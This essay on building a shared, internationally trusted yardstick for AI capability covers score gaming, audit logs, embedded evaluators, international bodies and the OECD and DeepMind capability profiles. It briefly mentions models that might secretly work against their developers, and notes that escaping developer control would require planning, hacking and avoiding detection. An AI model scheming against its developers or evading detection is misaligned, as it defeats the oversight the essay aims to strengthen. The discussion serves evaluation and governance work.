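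Proof is the harder problem, because a low score can come from sabotage or from an honest but clumsy test, and the two may look the same from outside. Punishing false statements about the procedure would be more practical than punishing suspicious scores. Developers could be required to register each test in advance and log every run, including the model version, harness and effort setting. An auditor can check the log against computing records, and leaving out a run would be an offence whether the result was high or low. Singh and colleagues similarly demand that no score ever disappear from Chatbot Arena. These rules would mean some loss of confidentiality, which developers will resist, as Anthropic did when it withheld details from METR's November report.

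The last defence is to base legal duties on measures other than the published index. The public could still compare models by a general score, while a regulator used tests for specific dangers. Developers would then have no legal reason to lower their scores on the public index, and little commercial reason to raise their scores on the regulator's tests.

A reasonable argument against this separation is that if one number served for both advertising and regulation, each kind of pressure would partly check the other. A company that wants to tell customers its model is the best in the world can't easily tell the regulator that it is mediocre. But this check fails for a model the company uses only internally, since it has no customers to impress. It also fails when a company keeps its score just below the regulatory threshold, because the number can still be impressive enough to advertise.

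A regulator could keep most of the benefit of a public index by using it to decide whom to audit, while basing duties only on its own tests. A model that ranked near the top of the index but did unexpectedly badly on the regulator's programming or biology tests would be an obvious candidate for an audit. Some of these models would simply be better at some subjects than others, without any gaming of the index, so the regulator should test again before imposing a fine.

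## Who could run an index that rival states accept?

The strongest AI developers are in the United States and China. Each country's regulators can audit companies in its own territory, but neither government can send auditors into the other's laboratories. Both would therefore need to trust the publisher of an index before acting on it.

The publisher of such an index can't depend on the companies or governments it measures. The World Bank raised China's rank when it needed its member states' support. The publisher also needs access to AI systems, including those not yet on sale, and has to let others check its methods while keeping developers' secrets. The states that the result would bind need a say in the rules, or they will leave after the first unfavorable result.

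### Open methods and secret questions

Two of these requirements conflict. If the publisher reveals its test questions, developers can train on them. If it hides them, a government whose models do badly can claim that the questions favour its rival, and no outsider can disprove the claim.

A publisher can keep the questions secret and release everything else, including the scoring code, the harness and the rules for choosing tasks. Before testing starts, it can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the question file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the publisher later retires and releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody swapped questions after seeing the results.

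That proves the questions stayed the same, but not that they were fair. To check for fairness, each side could inspect a random sample before the test. Suppose 20 of 200 questions favour one country's models. If the other side draws 20 at random, it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one slanted question, though its inspectors would still have to recognise the slant. The publisher would then discard the 20 questions it had shown.

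This would work reasonably well for mathematics or programming but badly for weapons, because a government's questions about viruses or flaws in power-station software reveal what its own experts know.

### Who pays for today's indices?

Google DeepMind's part in the paper behind the ECI raises a question about the index's independence. But Epoch AI owns the index, and outsiders can check the calculation in its public code. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, which limits the effect of any one of them. Nothing suggests that the funding helped Google, whose models don't lead the ECI.

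An earlier arrangement did more harm to Epoch's reputation. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Epoch admitted that it should have pressed for the right to disclose this sooner, and it withheld some problems from OpenAI as a check.

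The company Artificial Analysis sells data and benchmarking services to businesses. Its founders have said in interviews that nobody can pay to appear on the public site, and that they test through anonymous accounts so that a provider can't give them a better model than its customers get. METR's *Featured Research* states that the nonprofit accepts no compensation from the companies for its evaluations. All these bodies still depend on developers for early access, and a developer can refuse access to a tester whose results it dislikes.

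Laboratories also grade themselves, and outside reviews give some idea of how well. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

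In each case the outside reviewers thought the company had judged itself too favourably, which is a good reason to keep self-graded results out of a shared index. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the reviewers and letting them publish their criticism.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

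Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among its terms.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require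 narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish its review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons.

METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace came from a separate, earlier arrangement, but it shows how much a company can redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish a growth rate on Anthropic's private version of the ECI, which covered unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that this rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

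An outsider can therefore report an index figure for models nobody else has seen while the inputs stay secret, but readers then have to trust the outsider. A Chinese ministry would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit chosen by the American company it was examining.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilot assessments, which it also counts towards the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce, a research laboratory, agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's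 own researchers.

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and that Transluce can use only pre-approved models and documents. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

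Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four partners credible and welcomes the programme, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. Under the terms he quotes from Apollo, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms include one useful protection, which is that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

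None of this work would produce comparable scores, because each assessor is studying a different question with different access. An earlier METR exercise came closer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The exercise is the best evidence so far that competing laboratories will accept one examiner. But all four companies are American, and each could decide which of its private information METR disclosed.

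### The public candidates

An international body would have a better claim to speak for several governments. Five already do related work:

| Body | American and Chinese involvement | Access to unreleased models | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | scientists from both, but Washington opposed the appointments | no right to any | yearly assessment of the evidence |
| International AI Safety Report | China takes part; Washington didn't back the 2026 edition | no right to any | reviews of research in 2025 and 2026 |
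| Network of government AI institutes | United States only | through some members' agreements with developers | joint tests of models |
| OECD | United States only | no right to any | policy data, company reporting, the OECD.AI Index |
| EU AI Office | neither, though it regulates their companies in the EU | can demand access to models on the EU market | enforcement of the AI Act |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest membership. Its 40 scientists serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate excludes military uses and gives it no power to inspect. It reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, and the Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

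The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, also reviews existing evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers to it. It is a plausible place to explain an index and its faults, but its authors can't test a model that a company keeps private.

The international network of AI institutes has the most relevant experience. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. By July 2025 its members had run three joint exercises, including tests in several languages and tests of agents. They ran these to improve their methods, not to rank models, but by running the same test in different countries they have already met many of the practical problems of a shared index. The main obstacle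 is that China isn't a member.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But a developer can avoid this by not offering a model in Europe, and the US government is unlikely to accept a European regulator as a neutral judge of American companies. China is not a member of the OECD, which also has no power to inspect.

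Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and campaign groups, runs a Progress Hub, but it records responsible practice and not capability.

The bodies that include both the United States and China have no access to the best models, and those with some access leave out China. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Each country would probably find it hard to accept a body based in the other.

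### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments announced a dialogue in September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The American version calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the names differ less than they seem to. Both versions mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither mentions measuring capabilities.

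Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be an easy way to begin, because two governments can agree on how to run a test without showing each other a model.

A joint index would need more agreement than the United States and China showed when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened controls on AI technology days earlier. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed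 global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

### Would either side let the other test its best models?

Probably no one could run such an index soon. A tester who can question a rival state's model at length learns what that state's hackers or weapons scientists could do with it, and can use the answers to train a competing model. A neutral country as tester would help only if both sides trusted its computer security, because anyone who steals a model's parameters has the model.

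Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases. But an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, whereas a thorough test of an AI model reveals much of what makes it valuable.

A more realistic arrangement would have each state's institute test its own country's models under a common protocol, with observers from rival states. The observers could check that the institute followed the procedure. They would find it much harder to check that the tested model was the country's best, so a government that wanted a low score could submit last year's model.

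An index without special access to the laboratories can test only models that are already public. Chinese developers release many of theirs for download, so other countries can test them without permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found them behind American models in performance and security. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, so Beijing could easily dismiss the findings. Chinese testers have a harder task, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. An institute in a third country that can use both, such as Singapore, could run the same tests on public models from each side. Its index would be fair to both but would leave out any models the laboratories hadn't released.

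### Lessons from the climate panel and the atomic agency

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gets rival states to agree on a summary of the science without inspecting anything. Its scientists assess published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. The scientists can refuse any change that the evidence doesn't support. Governments therefore have a say without controlling the scientific findings, and they find it hard to disown a summary they approved.

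The method suits AI less well for two reasons. An IPCC assessment takes five years or more, while FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months. Climate scientists can also use thermometer and satellite data from many countries, but much of the best evidence about AI is inside a few companies. Having a say in the process also doesn't guarantee lasting support. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

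Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count and measure nuclear material and try to detect any diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these inspections for all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises submit only the civilian sites they choose. In AI, the United States and China would resemble those five, so the IAEA is a weak precedent for inspecting the countries that matter most.

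Inspectors can also miss what a state doesn't declare. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared material. The agency later gained wider rights to visit other sites and take environmental samples.

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. An inspector can count them without seeing a model, and a small hidden stock may not matter much at first. If 2,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second and were busy 40% of the time, they would need almost four years to reach 10^26 operations, the American legal threshold. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then a year later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight months.

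The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its significant quantity, and it would need capability tests that both governments accepted to know by how much.

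## What should a shared yardstick measure, and in what form?

An index could give each model a single score, a profile (a set of separate scores or levels), or a headline score with a profile below it. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis lead with a single score and publish more detailed scores beside it. The OECD and Google DeepMind started with profiles based on human abilities.

### The OECD's nine scales

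In June 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, which are separate from its index of countries. They rate AI in nine domains on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, and a level 5 system can do everything that the matching human ability covers. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024:

| Domain | Level | What the best systems could or couldn't do |
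|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | wide knowledge in many languages, but invented facts and weak analytical reasoning |
| Creativity | 3 | surprising strategies in board games |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | generalised from stored knowledge, but didn't learn from experience |
| Vision | 3 | coped with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
| Social interaction | 2 | good memory for social details, limited social perception |
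| Problem solving | 2 | superhuman in narrow fields such as logistics planning |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | monitored their own understanding, but struggled with unfamiliar information |
| Manipulation | 2 | handled varied objects in controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | did short, well-defined tasks in mostly static places |

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts use benchmarks where good ones exist, along with competitions and studies of single systems. They rely largely on judgement for social interaction and creativity because these have no formal tests.

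The table combines ratings from different systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, earned the 3 for creativity, while language models typically got a 2. Both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog Aibo are at level 2 for social interaction, although GPT-4o has no body and Aibo is far worse at solving problems. The profile therefore shows what at least one AI system can do in each area, and it couldn't rank laboratories.

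A level also doesn't mean the same thing in every domain. The OECD expects systems to stop hallucinating (inventing facts) at level 5 of its knowledge scale, but to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3 of its metacognition scale. It accepts that it may need to harmonise the two. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The average of the nine ratings, 2.4, therefore has no clear meaning.

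Even the rule for awarding a level is unsettled. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described, while the chapter on method says that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. Language models got a 3 under the looser rule but would have got a 2 under the stricter one.

The OECD planned its first update for the start of 2026, but as of June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no new ratings. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which sets out the team's work for 2026, still labels the indicators a beta version. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* had promised that the next edition would rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Meanwhile, the highest ECI score rose from about 142, for a model released a month after the ratings, to 174.

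In May 2026 the team published an exposure measure that compares the profile's nine ratings with what each occupation requires and condenses the shortfall into one number, the AI Capability Gap. The OECD found the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility for complex decisions. This is a sensible way to get one number out of a profile, because the job's requirements determine which abilities count.

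### From "Levels of AGI" to a cognitive profile

Google DeepMind's first attempt, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), sorted AI systems into levels by comparing them with people. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A second dimension separates narrow systems from general ones. The Go program AlphaGo counted as a narrow Virtuoso system, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the general systems of about 2024 had only reached Emerging.

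One objection to this ladder is that it classes every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

In March 2026 DeepMind moved to a full profile of cognitive faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

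Their protocol has three stages. For each faculty, testers give the system a broad set of private tasks that a third party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

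Since 2023, DeepMind has changed its scale's comparison group from skilled adults to adults in general, so the "50th percentile" is now easier to reach in any field that takes training. A claim that AI has reached the human median could be true on the newer scale but false on the older one.

Percentiles also can't measure improvement beyond the best person in the sample. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are above the 99th percentile, and a model that beats all ten can't score any higher, however much it improves. The OECD sees an advantage in scales based on human abilities, because those abilities change little while AI benchmarks become obsolete. That advantage holds up to the human level, but a regulator worried about systems well beyond it would still need something like the ECI.

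So far the framework has been applied only to three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind has launched a public contest to fill them (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

The example of a system above the human median on all ten faculties sets a more demanding standard than it sounds. If people's scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities do correlate, and at a typical correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would be. About 90% of people would therefore fail a test that might be described as "matching the average human".

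### Level gates

A test of this kind is a level gate, where a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, states the rule as

F_f ≥ θ_f,ℓ for every family f

where F_f is the system's score in family f and θ_f,ℓ is the threshold for level ℓ. The score is the system's worst result on any set of tests in the family, and the system has to stay above the threshold when testers vary the tasks somewhat. The separate family scores are the main result, and a single score is optional.

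Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes actual thresholds. Ten axes, each running from 0 to 1, feed an "AAI Index" (for "autonomous AI"), and gates on the axes separate levels from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, full AGI. Here are the default gates on five axes, with scores for two invented systems:

| Axis | AAI-2 gate | AAI-3 gate | System A | System B |
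|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Coordination with others | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages are equal, but on these five axes A reaches AAI-3 while B doesn't even reach AAI-2, because of its memory. The AAI Index, a geometric mean, would barely separate them, at 0.69 for A and 0.66 for B. An employer handing over a month-long project would learn more from the gate than from either average.

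Choosing a gate's threshold is a value judgement, just as choosing a weight is. For example, AAI-2 requires a system to keep improving itself for at least seven days, so a highly capable system that never revised itself would stay at AAI-1 with today's simple agents. Gates are also sensitive to noise. Suppose a system's true ability is one standard error above the threshold on each of ten axes. It has an 84% chance of passing any one gate but, if the errors are independent, only an 18% chance of passing all ten. Testers would have to repeat tests when a score falls near a threshold, or demand less certainty on each axis.

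Both papers are proposals without broad testing. One analyses no data, and the other illustrates its scale with synthetic experiments.

### When one ability is enough

Requiring a minimum score on every ability makes sense for testing whether a system is general, since one serious gap shows that it isn't. Using the same rule to decide when safety duties begin would be dangerous, because a model that could design a virus but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation would fail the memory requirement and stay at a low level.

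*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against tying policy to AGI at all, because a system could threaten national security without being able to fold clothes. It singles out sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

The two rules use the same scores in opposite ways:

- A system is general if its *smallest* margin over the thresholds is at least zero.
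- A danger trigger fires if its *largest* margin over the hazard limits is at least zero.

A model might score 95 in virology and 20 in everything else, with every threshold at 60. Its largest margin would be +35, so the duties would apply, even though its smallest would be −40 and nobody could call it general.

Uncertainty should also count in opposite directions for claims of capability and for safety limits. If a model scores 57 in virology, with an interval from 50 to 64, its developer can't claim that it has passed a threshold of 60, but a regulator can't rule that out either. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed a threshold. If duties begin whenever the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold, a developer who thinks its model is harmless has a reason to pay for a more precise test. This rule would cause more false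 alarms, so the first duty should be something cheap, such as further testing.

Some hazards require several abilities at once. To escape its developer's control, a model might have to plan, hack and avoid detection, and weakness in any of these could stop it. A regulator could therefore impose the duties only when a model has all the abilities required for at least one hazard. But it would need to choose those abilities carefully, because a user can often supply what the model lacks. For example, a notebook file makes up for much of a model's missing memory.

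### The case against profiles

Profiles are harder to communicate. Nine ratings don't fit in a headline, and METR's chart became famous partly because it shows one quantity. For hazards, a publisher could copy the American air quality index, which takes its daily value from whichever pollutant is worst and names that pollutant, so the public gets one number and still learns what the danger is. For general capability, the publisher could print the range beside the score. Mistral Large 4's 26 on the Intelligence Index would become "26 (13–41)", showing that its scores vary widely across categories, though many people would still quote only the 26.

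Experts also disagree about levels. The OECD says that many researchers may not accept its judgements. A single score doesn't remove this disagreement, since someone still has to choose the tests and weights, but a level can make an opinion look like a measurement. The best remedy is to publish the experts' votes, so that readers can see, for example, that 18 of 30 chose level 3 and 12 chose level 2. The OECD has planned a monthly expert survey that could supply such figures.

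A more serious weakness is that coarse levels hide fast change. The OECD placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and they could improve a great deal before reaching level 4. All nine of its ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes to building the scales with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top. Anyone tracking the pace of AI needs continuous scores underneath the levels. Coarseness is partly an advantage for legal duties, because a small revision to the data will rarely move a model to another level.

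### Which form suits which use

No form is best for all four uses of a yardstick, and each use needs different contents:

| Use | Form | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | headline score with a short profile | general capability with its uncertainty; length of tasks done unaided, by field |
| Tracking the pace of change | one long-running score beside separate series | general capability with its uncertainty; contribution to AI research; cost of reaching a fixed level |
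| Comparing laboratories or countries | profile from a single test protocol | capability by field; reliability; cost; languages and modalities, such as speech and images |
| Triggering duties | separate limits, never averaged | each specific hazard; contribution to AI research; observed behaviour |

Task lengths are more familiar to the public than points on an arbitrary scale, and naming the field the tasks come from keeps readers from applying a software result to every job.

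One score can be enough to track the pace of AI progress if its makers keep the method consistent. The other series serve as a check on it. If general capability seemed to speed up while the cost of reaching a fixed level kept falling at its old rate, a change in the tests would be the first explanation to check. AI's contribution to AI research belongs both here, as an early sign of acceleration, and among the triggers.

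Comparisons should measure reliability, because an average success rate is little guide to whether people can depend on a system. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete five independent steps 59% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% will do so 95% of the time. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. They also want testers to record speed, since an assistant that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

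The list for duties includes observed behaviour because it shows a model's propensities. Burnell and colleagues exclude propensities from their ten faculties and treat them separately. A standard should do the same, because if it averaged good behaviour and hacking skill into one score, a model that behaved better in tests could become a much better hacker without its score getting worse.

None of this replaces testing a system on the job it will do. A hospital that wants to use a model for triage should test it on triage, whatever the model's profile.

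### Rules for building and revising the standard

In 2008, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook for building composite indicators. For its own index of countries, the OECD documents how it harmonises the data, fills in missing values, puts the indicators on a common scale, and weights and combines them. A yardstick for AI systems would need at least as much documentation, and stricter rules for revision because its tests quickly stop being useful.

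A shared yardstick would have to begin with a written definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration more than a finding. But it shows how much depends on details that definitions tend to leave out, such as which people the system has to beat, at which tasks and with what help. Aguilera Briones also wants a standard to state who wrote it, who gains from it and who may change it.

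The publisher should then freeze each version for a stated period. In the AAI proposal, Chojecki would publish the top and bottom reference points of every axis and the method of counting costs, and keep them all fixed while a leaderboard runs. Otherwise a developer could appear to improve because the publisher had redefined the top of the scale.

When a new version of the index replaces an old one, both should run for some months on the same models, including weaker ones. This overlap matters most where a legal duty depends on a score. Suppose a law had applied to every model scoring at least 60 on the Intelligence Index of July 2026. The law would have covered Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, revisions to the index had put the three models at 51, 50 and 47 respectively. A new limit of 48, 49 or 50 would have kept the law's coverage of these models the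 same. A limit of 47 would have added Sol, and a limit of 51 would have dropped Fable 5, though neither model had changed. Lawmakers can see these effects only if someone has scored the same models on both versions.

The publisher should also show how much each ranking depends on the weights. It could report the share of all possible weightings under which one model leads another. For example, a model that scores 80 and 40 on two tests leads one that scores 55 and 60 under 56% of weightings, so readers can see that the two are close.

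An index needs a rule for missing results that gives nobody a reason to hide them. Filling the gap with the median, as Stanford does for countries, rewards anyone whose true result is worse than the median. A publisher could instead print the range of averages that the missing result allows. If a model averages 60 out of 100 on eight tests and has no score on a ninth, its average on all nine lies between about 53 and 64. With gates and triggers, the consequence should fall on whoever withheld the result. A developer that submits no memory test shouldn't get credit for passing the memory gate, and a model without a virology test should face the same duties as one that exceeded the virology limit.
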